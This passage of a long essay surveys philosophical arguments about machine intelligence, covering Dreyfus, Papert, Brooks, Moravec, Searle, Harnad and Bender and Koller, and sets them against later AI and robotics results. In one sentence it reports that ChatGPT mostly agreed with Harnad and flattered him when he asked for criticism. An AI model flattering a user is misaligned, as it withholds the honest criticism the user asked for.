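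He was right about ping-pong. Russell Andersson of Bell Labs had a robot playing it in the 1980s. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its robot had won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the most advanced players.

Papert separated three claims in Dreyfus's work: that there is a limit to what computers can do, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit was close. He pointed out that knowing a limit exists doesn't help a researcher who doesn't know where it is. He also thought Dreyfus collected difficulties with particular programs, which Newell and Simon had honestly reported, and declared them obstacles for every possible program.

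Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade or so, and never asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". The Llama model in Jones and Bergen's experiment needs about 44 million times the memory of an IBM 701. Extra capacity would not have fixed the programs of 1965, but it made other methods practical.

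Papert also had a good reply to Dreyfus's argument from what thinking feels like. When Papert looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign that his retina was a mosaic of separate cells. Introspection, which Dreyfus relied on heavily, is therefore weak evidence that no step-by-step process lies behind an experience.

Papert was less convincing about progress. "There is no stagnation," he wrote, and he took the lack of dramatic new programs as a sign that the field was maturing, as aviation had. But some of the difficulties Dreyfus had described, such as the ambiguity of ordinary language, held up symbolic AI for decades.

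In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost, to the delight of the AI researchers. He protested that he had never said computers would never play chess. His 1965 text supports him, since he wrote only that "no chess program can play even amateur chess" at the time, and he classed chess as a game that a computer could in principle calculate. The match showed that his description was out of date, or soon would be, but it did not bear on his argument about context. However, he had also suggested that programs were close to the limit of what they could do, and chess programs turned out to be far from it.

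### What digital computers did later

Dreyfus divided intelligent activities into four areas, which makes it unusually easy to see where he expected computers to fail:

| Area | Some of his examples | His verdict in 1972 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Word-by-word translation | Programmable | Programs already did it |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, reading typed print | Programmable | Programs already did much of it |
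| Complex formal | Chess, Go, proofs with no mechanical method | Programmable in principle, only partly in practice | Computers beat top players at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016 |
| Non-formal | Translating by context, recognising distorted patterns | No kind of program | Neural networks do both |

In the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) revisited the four fields in which Dreyfus had found stagnation and judged that neural networks now outperform people in all of them except problem solving. This may be too generous for translation, since a good translator of novels does more than convey the meaning. Problem solving has also become less of an exception since 2024, as the results in mathematics show.

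Dreyfus was largely right about symbolic AI. The most determined attempt to prove him wrong was probably Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. Its staff entered millions of facts and rules over several decades, but it never understood ordinary text as a person does. Some systems now handle everyday language well, but they learned to do so from examples instead of hand-written rules.

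Dreyfus was wrong about digital computers, and the way language models handle words whose meanings depend on each other shows why. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, then adjusts every list based on the others, often dozens of times. "Knife" starts with the same numbers in a sentence about surgery as in one about butter, but ends with different ones. The model doesn't have to settle one word's meaning before working on the others, because all the lists start as rough guesses and change together. Papert anticipated part of this answer in 1968, when he observed that a symbol can be definite as a symbol and still stand for something indefinite.

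The regress of contexts fails for a similar reason. A language model applies rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and none of them is about knives. Premise 1 is true of these rules, but the regress arises only from rules about what things mean.

Dreyfus had seen this distinction himself. He wrote in 1972 that the brain might be a large network of randomly connected neurons, and that a program could simulate such a network without following any of the rules of thumb Simon was looking for. He used the point to argue that the biology of the brain didn't support symbolic AI. He doesn't seem to have noticed that it could also undermine his own conclusion about digital machines.

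Dreyfus stated the epistemological assumption as the view that whatever people can understand, they can express in Boolean functions, which combine yes-or-no values by rules such as "and" and "or". A language model running on a digital computer is, strictly speaking, an enormous Boolean function. If its performance counts as understanding, the assumption has turned out much closer to true than Dreyfus expected. But the people who held it hoped to write the knowledge down in a form they could read, and nobody can read the knowledge in a model stored as a list of 405 billion numbers.

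A defender could still point to Dreyfus's qualifications. He said he was arguing only against programming a computer with fully formed adult intelligence, and he left open whether a "child computer" might learn its way there. He also called the human way of being in a situation "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques". But a limit of principle should not depend on what techniques people can conceive of at the time. That qualification makes the claim nearly impossible to refute, though the claim looks false without it.

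### Dreyfus on neural networks

The Dreyfus brothers took up neural networks again in their 1988 essay *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which described two schools that had competed since the 1950s. One treated intelligence as problem solving and relied on logic, while the other treated it as learning and relied on statistics. The brothers were more sympathetic to the second, because a network can learn a skill without anyone stating the theory behind it.

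But they doubted that a network would learn the right thing. After seeing some examples, it has to treat new cases as similar to them or different, and any two things are similar in endless ways. A network might go by a resemblance that no person would notice or care about. They argued that it would judge similarity as we do only if it shared our needs and emotions and had a body much like ours.

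A fair prediction to draw from this is that networks without bodies will generalise in ways people find bizarre. It has partly come true. In 2013 researchers found that they could make an image-recognition network mislabel a photograph by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. Language models also make peculiar mistakes, but they usually judge similarity as people do, which is why people can use them. They learned this from a vast amount of human writing and from people who rated their answers. The brothers were right that a sense of similarity has to come from somewhere, but it can come from sources other than a body.

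In 2007 Dreyfus said of his opponents, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up." This was a reasonable verdict on symbolic AI. But five years later neural networks began to win the main image recognition competitions, and in 2016, the year before Dreyfus died, the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo used a network to pick out promising moves and a search to follow them up. Dreyfus had said that people do much the same, and he called the two steps "zeroing in" and "counting out". He had thought the kind of machine AlphaGo ran on was unsuited to zeroing in.

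### Brooks's robots

Brooks shared many of Dreyfus's complaints about symbolic AI but said he had not got them from German philosophy. He set out his alternative in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He argued that an intelligent system's representations must be "grounded in the physical world", and that researchers should begin by building simple but complete creatures that sense and act, then add abilities one at a time.

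Earlier robots, such as Shakey, built a model of their surroundings, used it to make a plan, and then carried out the plan. This was slow, and the model might be wrong by the time the robot moved. Brooks connected sensing to action directly, in layers, a design he called the subsumption architecture. In one of his robots, the bottom layer kept it from bumping into things. The next layer made it wander by choosing a new direction every few seconds, and a third picked out distant places and steered towards them. All the layers ran at once. A higher layer could override a lower one, but if the higher layer failed, the robot still avoided obstacles.

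The parts of Herbert, a robot that collected empty drink cans from offices at MIT, had to communicate very little with each other. The robot's hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between the fingers. The program that moved the arm sent no signal to the hand. It moved the fingers to either side of a can, and the hand closed because the can broke the beam.

Brooks summed up the approach by calling the world its own best model. Dreyfus had reported a similar idea in 1972. The team at the Stanford Research Institute had struggled to simulate a robot's environment and decided that the most economical store of information about the real world was the real world itself.

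Brooks appealed to evolution to argue that sensing and acting were the hard part, much as I. J. Good had done with his small lizard. People have had writing for only about 5,000 years, so Brooks inferred that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once sensing and acting are in place. The argument may be a good guide to what was hard to evolve, but engineers can start from things that evolution and culture have already produced, including libraries full of writing.

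Brooks's programme did well at first as engineering. He co-founded iRobot, which sold tens of millions of Roomba vacuum cleaners. The Roomba, which keeps going after it bumps into a chair, is the kind of creature he described. The programme had less success in building up from there to human abilities. In 1993 his group at MIT began work on Cog, a robot with a head, arms and a torso that they hoped would develop somewhat as an infant does. When the project ended about ten years later, Cog could follow a face and reach for objects, but its abilities were far short of a small child's.

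### Whether a machine without a body can be intelligent

Dreyfus himself chose mathematics as a test, though it may seem an unfair one because mathematicians can work without moving or seeing. He thought that when there is no mechanical method for finding a proof, people need insight into which steps are essential, and that this insight depends on the human way of being in the world. In 1972, he listed the failure "to prove any interesting theorems" among his evidence.

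FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, which QbitAI published in September 2026, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. People chose the problems and made sure each had a definite answer, so the result doesn't show that a machine can tell which questions are worth asking. But solving such problems requires the ability to find a promising approach, and Dreyfus thought nobody knew how to program that ability.

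If solving research problems in mathematics takes intelligence, the claim that intelligence requires a body is false, because machines without bodies now solve some of them. Anyone who still defends the claim has to deny that this work takes intelligence and explain what would. If their answer is "living as a human being does", the claim becomes true by definition, and no machine could be evidence for or against it.

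A more careful defender might make a different claim from Dreyfus's, that the machine got its intelligence from the people with bodies whose writing it learned from, but this is false at least in Go. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned only from the rules and from games against itself, and it became stronger than the version that had learned from people. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and no machine has learned ordinary language without a human source. Whether a machine that learns words only from other words can mean anything by them is a separate question.

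### Whether robots were the best route

Brooks's advice to start with robots is a claim about order, so it can be wrong even if his robots were good. He expected language and reasoning to come fairly easily once machines could sense and act. But machines learned to converse and do research-level mathematics while household robots still had trouble doing laundry.

Roboticists have since begun to use language models, which reverses the order Brooks recommended. In 2023 Google DeepMind described RT-2, a robot controller built from a model trained on text and pictures from the web. Its developers trained the model further on records of robots at work, writing each movement as a string of numbers so that the model could produce actions the same way it produced words. RT-2 could follow some instructions that depended on things it had learned only from the web.

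This is the strongest evidence against Brooks's route, but the comparison is uneven. Companies have put far more money and computing power into language models than anyone put into robots like Herbert, and there was no supply of recorded robot experience comparable to the text on the web. Robots were not the quickest way to machines that reason, but language models may not be the quickest way to machines that can look after a house. Brooks may still be right that building such a robot will require something that text does not contain.

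### Why hands are harder than theorems

Hans Moravec gave the best-known statement of his paradox in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this as Brooks did, but also gave a reason why people misjudge the difficulty. Abstract thought is a recent trick, he argued, and we find it hard because we are not yet very good at it.

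The explanation works better for manual skill than for vision. It implies that machines should have found vision harder than language, since vision is far older, but by 2015 neural networks could label photographs about as accurately as people on a standard test, several years before any machine could hold a decent conversation. A simpler explanation is that networks do well where there are plenty of examples to learn from. The web was full of captioned pictures and text, but nobody had been recording what fingers feel.

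In 2025, several companies hoped to teach humanoid robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people at work. Brooks answered in his September essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that videos leave out touch, on which people depend heavily. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He described an experiment in which a person took a match from a box and lit it in about seven seconds. When the experimenters numbed the person's fingertips, it took roughly four times as long, although the person's eyes, muscles and experience had not changed.

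The experiment shows that people need touch to light a match quickly, but this doesn't fully support Brooks's argument, because the person with numb fingers still managed to light one. A machine that had practised without touch from the start might also do better than someone who had just lost their sense of touch.

Some later results count against Brooks's view. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a model, π*0.6, that controlled robots as they folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. The robots used cameras and simple grippers with no sense of touch. Letting the model learn from its own attempts roughly halved its failures on some of the hardest tasks. An earlier model from the same company had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. In January 2026 Figure, one of the companies Brooks had criticised, showed a humanoid robot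 unloading and reloading a dishwasher on its own. But that robot had touch sensors in its fingertips, which is consistent with Brooks's view. The companies reported all these results themselves, and a video of a robot succeeding doesn't show how often it fails.

Brooks has made his views unusually easy to check. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he promised to review every year until 2050. The ones about robots include these:

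| Milestone | Brooks's date |
|---|---|
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | Not before 2026 |
| Robot that gives old people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030, but by 2040 |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 |

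A forecast that something will not happen before a given date can fail only if it happens early, so a sceptic who makes many such forecasts will look good for a long time when progress is slow. Progress has not been slow lately, so these forecasts now carry a real risk of being wrong. The one about hands also gives a latest date, so Brooks could be wrong if success comes too early or too late. In his January 2026 review, he added that the dexterity of deployed robots would remain far below that of human hands beyond 2036.

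None of the robots described here comes close to refuting the forecast about hands. Folding shirts with two-fingered grippers is useful, but a person can also thread a needle, peel an orange and find a key at the bottom of a bag without looking. Robotics has no test of such skills as widely accepted as FrontierMath, so nobody can say exactly how large the gap is. The claim that bodily skill is harder to build than reasoning is still the best supported of the three, though it may hold only until someone collects enough data on touch.

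## Searle and Harnad on meaning in computers and robots

A machine that solves research problems in mathematics might still not know what its words mean. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued in 1980 that running the right program could never be enough to give a machine that knowledge. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's paper, agreed with him about computers but not about robots. Searle was willing to suppose that the machine performed perfectly, but Harnad had expectations about how well it could perform, and language models have surprised him.

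### The man in the room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) used the example of a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most people asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the answer isn't in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because its makers had given it general information about restaurants.

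Searle argued against "strong AI", the view that a computer running the right program literally understands a story, and that the program explains how people understand stories. He had no objection to "weak AI", which uses computers as tools for testing theories about the mind.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. The rules are the program. He doesn't know that the batches contain background information, a story and questions about the story, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories, and people outside find both sets of answers equally good, although he understands only the English.

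The argument can be set out like this:

1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle, in the room, runs the program.
3. Searle, in the room, does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Since the choice of program and language makes no difference, Searle concluded that no program is enough by itself for "intentionality", the philosophers' word for the way a thought is about something. A program handles symbols by their form, and he held that form alone does not give them meaning, so a computer has what he called syntax but no semantics.

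Searle thought that some machines can think, because a brain is a machine and it thinks. An artificial machine might think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and he considered it an empirical question whether other materials could have them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his broader target was functionalism, which defines a mental state by the causal role it plays, whatever it is made of. Computational functionalism, which Butlin and Long's group assumed, is a version of that view.

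Searle also argued that we have no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. But a simulated calculator gives real sums, and understanding might be more like addition than like rain. Searle would answer that a calculator doesn't really add either, because its "4" means four only to the people who use it. This answer is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already share his view of calculators.

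### The systems reply

Searle had presented his example to AI researchers, and he labelled their replies by where he had heard them. The systems reply, from Berkeley, is an objection to premise 1. According to this reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. The man's ignorance of Chinese then proves no more than the ignorance of a single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain.

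Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him. He would still not understand Chinese, so the system would not understand it either.

Some defenders reply that the man would now contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objected that the two are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that if having the right inputs and outputs made a subsystem understand, his stomach would understand too, since someone could describe digestion as information processing.

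Searle's answer has a gap. The man says he knows no Chinese, but this doesn't show that nothing in him understands it, because something might go on inside him that he can't report. Similarly, a modern computer can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitated console can run a chess game. The imitating program contains nothing about chess, but the computer is still playing it.

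Searle also made the good point that the systems reply gives no reason to believe the system understands except that its answers are good. The two sides disagreed about whether good answers are enough to show understanding, so neither has a proof.

The size of the calculation also matters, because picturing a man with a rule book is much of what makes premise 3 persuasive. To produce one word as Llama-3.1-405B does, the man would need about 800 billion multiplications and additions, which would take more than 25,000 years at one a second. Searle can say that the size makes no difference in principle. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that his argument assumes that intuitions about the room are a good guide to programs in general, and few people have reliable intuitions about a calculation that long.

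They also find that the argument assumes people do more than manipulate symbols. One of the three authors suggests that perhaps we don't, and that evolution may simply have given us mental symbols that correspond to things in the world.

### The robot reply

The robot reply, which came from Yale, concerns a computer placed inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can walk about, hammer nails and eat. The robot's word for hamburgers would have a connection with hamburgers that Schank's program lacked. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the reply resembles theories that causal connections determine what a word refers to.

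Searle said that people who make the robot reply tacitly concede that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, since they add a connection with the outside world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs, but he knows neither fact and is still just matching shapes. He concluded that he understands nothing more than before, and that the robot has no thoughts about anything.

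Searle's answer to the robot reply is weaker than his answer to the systems reply, which relied on everything in the system being inside the man. The robot's camera and legs are outside him. Harnad makes a similar objection in *Language writ large* (2025). He argues that a program is the same whatever runs it, so Searle can run it himself and report that he understands nothing. But seeing and moving take more than running a program, so Searle could do all the robot's calculations without becoming the robot.

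A defender of Searle can say that a camera delivers only numbers, so the robot's computer just gets more symbols, and that a robot that understood its words would presumably still understand them if it shut its eyes and kept still. The disagreement is about whether a word's meaning depends only on what happens inside a head or also on how the head is connected to things outside it. If the connection counts, it is a mistake to ask the man inside the room what he understands. But even if Harnad is right, he has shown only that the Chinese room argument doesn't apply to robots, not that any robot understands.

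### Why no test score can refute Searle

Searle's thought experiment assumes that the program answers as well as a native speaker, so a real program that does well is not evidence against his argument. Searle himself said that two systems could both pass the Turing test while only one of them understood.

Searle treated robots the same way. One reply to his argument combined the others by describing a robot that behaves exactly like a person and has a computer programmed with every synapse of a human brain. Searle agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe the robot had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. Once we learned that a program accounted for its behaviour, he said, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

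Searle's argument also covers neural networks. To answer people who proposed simulating a Chinese speaker's neurons, he imagined the man working a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man follows rules for which valves to open and close, and a Chinese answer comes out. Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese. It would make no difference to him that a language model learned its numbers from examples, because a computer running the finished model is still following a program.

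Searle's premises imply that even the brain cannot produce understanding just by running a program. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a thought experiment, and brain research could not easily refute it. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do with language by the calculations their neurons perform, Searle would have to say that the explanation left out understanding.

A mistake in Searle's argument, such as the one the systems reply alleges, would count against him. Because he put no limit on performance, his argument alone cannot show that computers will fail at a task. A critic who says a computer will never translate poetry well because it doesn't understand poems also needs the premise that translating poetry well requires understanding. Searle did not supply that premise, and his own example assumes that a program without understanding could answer questions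 perfectly.

### Predictions extracted from Searle's paper

Armstrong and colleagues accept that the thought experiment seems useless for predicting AI. But they noticed that Searle also criticised the AI research of his day, which he had no logical need to do, and they extracted three predictions from the intuitions behind the paper. Each needs an extra assumption, which they sometimes state and sometimes leave implicit:

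| Extracted prediction | Extra assumption | Their verdict in 2014 | Verdict now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical progress on the gap between syntax and semantics may help people design better AI | Designers don't yet grasp what real understanding involves, and building it in would be useful | Correct | Little evidence for it |
| Supporters of symbolic AI wrongly credit simple programs with understanding, and their approach will not succeed | A program needs real understanding to cope outside a narrow setting | Correct | Correct, but the assumption is in trouble |
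| Other things being equal, a project using brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies what the mind does | Understanding is harder to simulate without having it | Too early to judge | Some evidence against it |

The first prediction came from Searle's quarrel with John McCarthy, who had written that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. Searle thought that any theory that implied this must be false. Armstrong and colleagues reasoned that if he was right, someone could ask what a machine would need to have real beliefs, and the answer might help engineers. They cited the move away from symbolic AI as proof that the prediction had come true. But engineers moved mainly because learning from data worked better than writing rules, and they did not need a philosophical account of meaning to discover that. The prediction is also very hard to refute because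 it is qualified by the word "may".

The move away from symbolic AI is much better evidence for the second prediction. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program about a world of toy blocks. SHRDLU responded suitably to the instruction "pick up a big red block", but it could not apply "red" or "big" to anything outside that world. They read Searle as saying, in part, that a programmer who labels a symbol "red" has not given the program the concept of red. Symbolic AI did fail to produce general intelligence, so the prediction was right.

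It now looks doubtful that SHRDLU was confined to blocks because it lacked understanding. Language models can discuss almost anything, and on Searle's view they understand no more than SHRDLU did. A follower of Searle can keep that view, but then has to give up the idea that a lack of understanding confined SHRDLU to blocks. Otherwise, language models presumably have some of the understanding that SHRDLU lacked.

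For the third prediction, Armstrong and colleagues imagined two teams racing to build a machine that passes the Turing test, one using standard programming techniques on a computer and the other using brain tissue or something like it. The language models that passed a five-minute version of the test in 2025 ran on ordinary digital chips. Searle thought that simulating neurons was just running another program, so on his terms the first team won, although someone else could call a neural network brain-like and award the race to the second team.

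This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because other things were not equal. Companies have spent enormous sums on language models, while hardly anybody has tried to build a talking machine out of living cells. Neither result would affect Searle's own argument, which does not assume that it is hard to simulate understanding without having it.

### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad thought the Chinese room pointed to a problem that engineers might be able to solve. In 1990 he called it the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who speaks no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads her only to more Chinese words, and she could keep looking them up forever without learning what any of them means. A code-breaker might get further, but only by using prior knowledge of the world and other languages.

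To escape the circle, the learner has to connect some words to things without using other words. Harnad gives the example of a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. She tries them and learns from the results which features mark the edible ones. This direct grounding needs no language. She can then describe the edible kind to a newcomer, who learns to recognise it without being poisoned. The newcomer's grounding is indirect, and it works only if he already knows what her words for the features refer to. Harnad concludes that grounding can't be indirect "all the way down".

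Relatively few words may need direct grounding. Harnad and his co-workers treated dictionaries as networks, linking each word to the words it helps define, and looked for the smallest set of words that could define all the rest. That set contained about 1,000 words, and many different sets of that size would work. Harnad warns that children don't learn language this way and that people need far more direct grounding than this minimum. The grounding doesn't have to come through sight or hearing. Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, learned language through her other senses and her ability to move and handle things.

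A program trained only on text has no directly grounded words, so by Harnad's reasoning it has no indirectly grounded ones either. He says it lacks grounding "completely, not partially". It can still teach a person what an unfamiliar word means, as a dictionary can, because the person supplies the grounding.

The dictionary example makes it very plausible that definitions alone can't tell a newcomer what words refer to. But a dictionary contains only a small part of what people write. The texts that language models learn from also record which things people find together, what causes what, and what people do about it. The example doesn't settle whether that much text could be enough to learn what words refer to.

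### T2 and T3

Harnad distinguishes two levels of Turing test. T2 is the familiar test, in which the machine only has to converse in text. T3 adds everything that people can do with their senses and bodies. A machine that passed T3 could talk about cats, recognise one, pick it up and feed it, and what it said about cats would fit what it did with them.

Both tests are much harder than the contests people have held. The machine must have all the general abilities of a normal human being and be indistinguishable from one to normal human beings, even over a lifetime. Harnad excludes twenty-minute contests with ten judges. By his standard no machine has passed T2, since the claimed passes of 2014 and 2025 were both based on five-minute conversations.

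Unlike Searle, Harnad could be persuaded by a machine's performance, if it passed T3. In the comments under *Steven Harnad*, a blog post about a podcast interview he gave in August 2023, a listener complained that nothing a language model could do would ever persuade him. A first-person reply, apparently from Harnad, said there was an empirical way to persuade him or anyone else, which was for the model to pass the robotic test and "walk the walk, not just talk the talk".

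This is a fair answer to the complaint, but T3 is a strange test for a language model. A model without a body is bound to fail it, and being unable to pick up a cat is weak evidence that it doesn't know what "cat" means. Passing would be more informative, since a machine that passed would plainly have connected its words to things.

Even a robot that passed T3 might not understand in Harnad's full sense. He holds that understanding a sentence feels like something, and he argues in *First, Scale Up to the Robotic Turing Test, Then Worry About Feeling* that only the machine could know whether it felt anything. T3 is therefore a good test of grounding but only indirect evidence of understanding.

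### Harnad's surprise

Harnad's 2025 paper is a long conversation with a January 2024 version of ChatGPT-4. He writes that nobody can say "hand on heart" that its abilities were no surprise, and that it does "so much better than we would have expected". He also says flatly that it does not understand, and that we don't understand how it does what it does.

To explain its success, he lists nine features of language and learning that might help a system with no grounding. One comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky's conjecture that the deepest rules of grammar are limits on what anyone can think. If so, a model that learned from human writing would pick up some of those limits. Another is that networks learning to sort things into kinds come to represent members of the same kind as more alike and members of different kinds as less alike. Similarly, two shades of green look more alike to people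 than a green and a blue that are just as far apart in the spectrum.

Harnad calls these suggestions hunches, and the conversation does little to test them. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT for criticism and counterexamples, but it mostly agreed with him, and he complained about its flattery.

If one of Harnad's hunches is right, his own description of language models as "completely" ungrounded is too strong. The word "cat" looks nothing like a cat, but he suggests that when there is enough text, the overall pattern of what people say and don't say might resemble what they are talking about. A language model could detect this resemblance even though no person could read enough to notice it. Harnad says in the same paper that if words resembled their objects, there would be no grounding problem. So if a large body of text resembles the world, a model that has learned its pattern has at least some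 connection with the world. Harnad thinks such features could not let a model out of the dictionary circle, because they only restrict what it is likely to say, but this relies on his principle that grounding must begin with the senses.

His list also includes "the dependence of T2 on T3", which is an odd explanation of ChatGPT's success. If conversing like a person depends on having a person's physical abilities, ChatGPT should have done badly, since it had none. The item makes more sense if he means that the people who wrote the training text had those abilities and that ChatGPT benefits from them indirectly. But in that case, a machine may not need such abilities of its own to converse well.

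When Harnad gave a talk on these ideas at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, its head, Yoshua Bengio, disagreed. Bengio said that language models have "another kind" of understanding, and that the methods behind them could be extended to the senses and probably to movement. Harnad replies in the paper that this has the order wrong, because grounding has to be built up from the senses, one category at a time. He argues that fitting a language model with a camera and arms would produce only "toy" grounding, and compares a robot that used a language model to a person looking things up in an encyclopedia.

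This disagreement has testable consequences. Google DeepMind's robot controller RT-2 is a small example of what Bengio described. Harnad could fairly call it a toy, because it comes nowhere near T3. But he calls the whole approach incoherent, which suggests the prediction that nobody will ever reach T3 by adding senses and limbs to a language model. One robot built that way would refute the prediction if it could do everything a person does. Harnad could partly avoid this refutation, because he has said that such a hybrid could only be a useful tool and not a model of human thought. However, a hybrid that passed T3 would meet the condition given in the reply under the blog post.

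### A failed expectation and an untouched thesis

Harnad was wrong about performance, by his own account. He expected much less from a machine trained on text, and he deserves credit for admitting it in print. How much this should count against him depends on what limit he had in mind and how firmly he believed in it, since declaring such performance impossible would have been a worse mistake than thinking it unlikely. We can't tell from his admission of surprise what the limit was or how sure he was of it.

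Harnad's expectation failed, but the failure does not refute his thesis that an ungrounded machine does not understand, because that thesis, like Searle's, is about the nature of a machine's mind.

The claim that T2 depends on T3 is harder to judge. Strictly, it means that no machine could pass T2 unless it could also pass T3, and this remains open because no machine has passed T2 as Harnad defines it. His test lasts a lifetime, so it gives no result for decades, and until then a defender of the claim can say that the machine would eventually fail. Supporters could make the claim easier to check by naming a shorter test they would accept, such as a year of daily correspondence with people who knew what to look for.

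The success of language models weakens the case for Harnad's thesis in one way. Computers used to be bad at conversation, and their lack of grounding seemed to explain why, which was a good reason to take the thesis seriously. Computers are no longer bad at conversation, so anyone who still thinks understanding requires grounding has to defend that view without that evidence.

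## The 2020 claim that text alone cannot teach meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, and would therefore fail a sensitive enough test of conversation. This prediction made their claim easier to test than Searle's. Forty years earlier, he had assumed that his imaginary program would pass perfectly, so no test could refute him. The best-known language models in 2020 were Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, and some researchers and journalists were already saying that such models understood language. Much stronger models arrived almost immediately, so people could soon check the prediction.

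### One side of a relation

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and write it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that e can evoke. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, concerns an actual window. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i, which a listener does by combining the conventional meaning of the words with guesses about the speaker and the situation.

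Their argument can be put like this:

1. A language model's training data contain only form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and things that are not form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

Premise 3 is the doubtful one. People often learn about things that are missing from their data, because those things left a pattern in it. Someone with a railway timetable but no map can work out roughly how far apart the stations are and draw a fair plan of the network, though the plan would not show which way is north. Bender and Koller accept something like this, since they say a model learns a "reflection" of meaning. People still dispute how much a learner can recover from the reflection, and whether the result should be called meaning.

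### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller illustrated the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

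Bender and Koller expected the octopus to manage small talk. If A describes a catapult she has made for coconuts, the octopus can send "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer similar messages that way, and A will supply the meaning herself. But if a bear chases A and she grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with real bears and sticks. According to Bender and Koller, listening for longer would not have changed this.

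They also tried GPT-2 in the octopus's place. Given the message about the bear and the sticks, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" When they framed the prompt as a plea to a survival expert, one output was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They then had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", and its outputs included seven, six, ten and five. They concluded that GPT-2 could not do the addition and, they would argue, neither could "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

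Two other examples were more abstract. A model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, but on no data from running them, should be unable to predict a program's output. Nor should a model be able to count the jumping dogs in a picture if it was trained on English text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing to connect them. Bender and Koller admitted that these tests were "patently unfair", but used them to draw attention to what the training data lacked.

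### How later models did on the examples

There was already evidence against the prediction about arithmetic when Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. At the end of May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a much larger model trained only to predict text. Given some worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got all of its developers' two-digit additions right and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. It can't have memorised many of the three-digit sums, because the developers searched the training text for them and found fewer than one in a hundred. But it got fewer than one in ten five-digit sums right, so it had not fully learned how to add.

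That is enough to refute the claim about any pure language model. It also weakens a more general argument in the paper, that a learner without meaning would have to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies. A model can learn part of a procedure instead. Still, arithmetic is the easiest case for learning from form, because the number eight, unlike a coconut, may be little more than its place among the other numbers.

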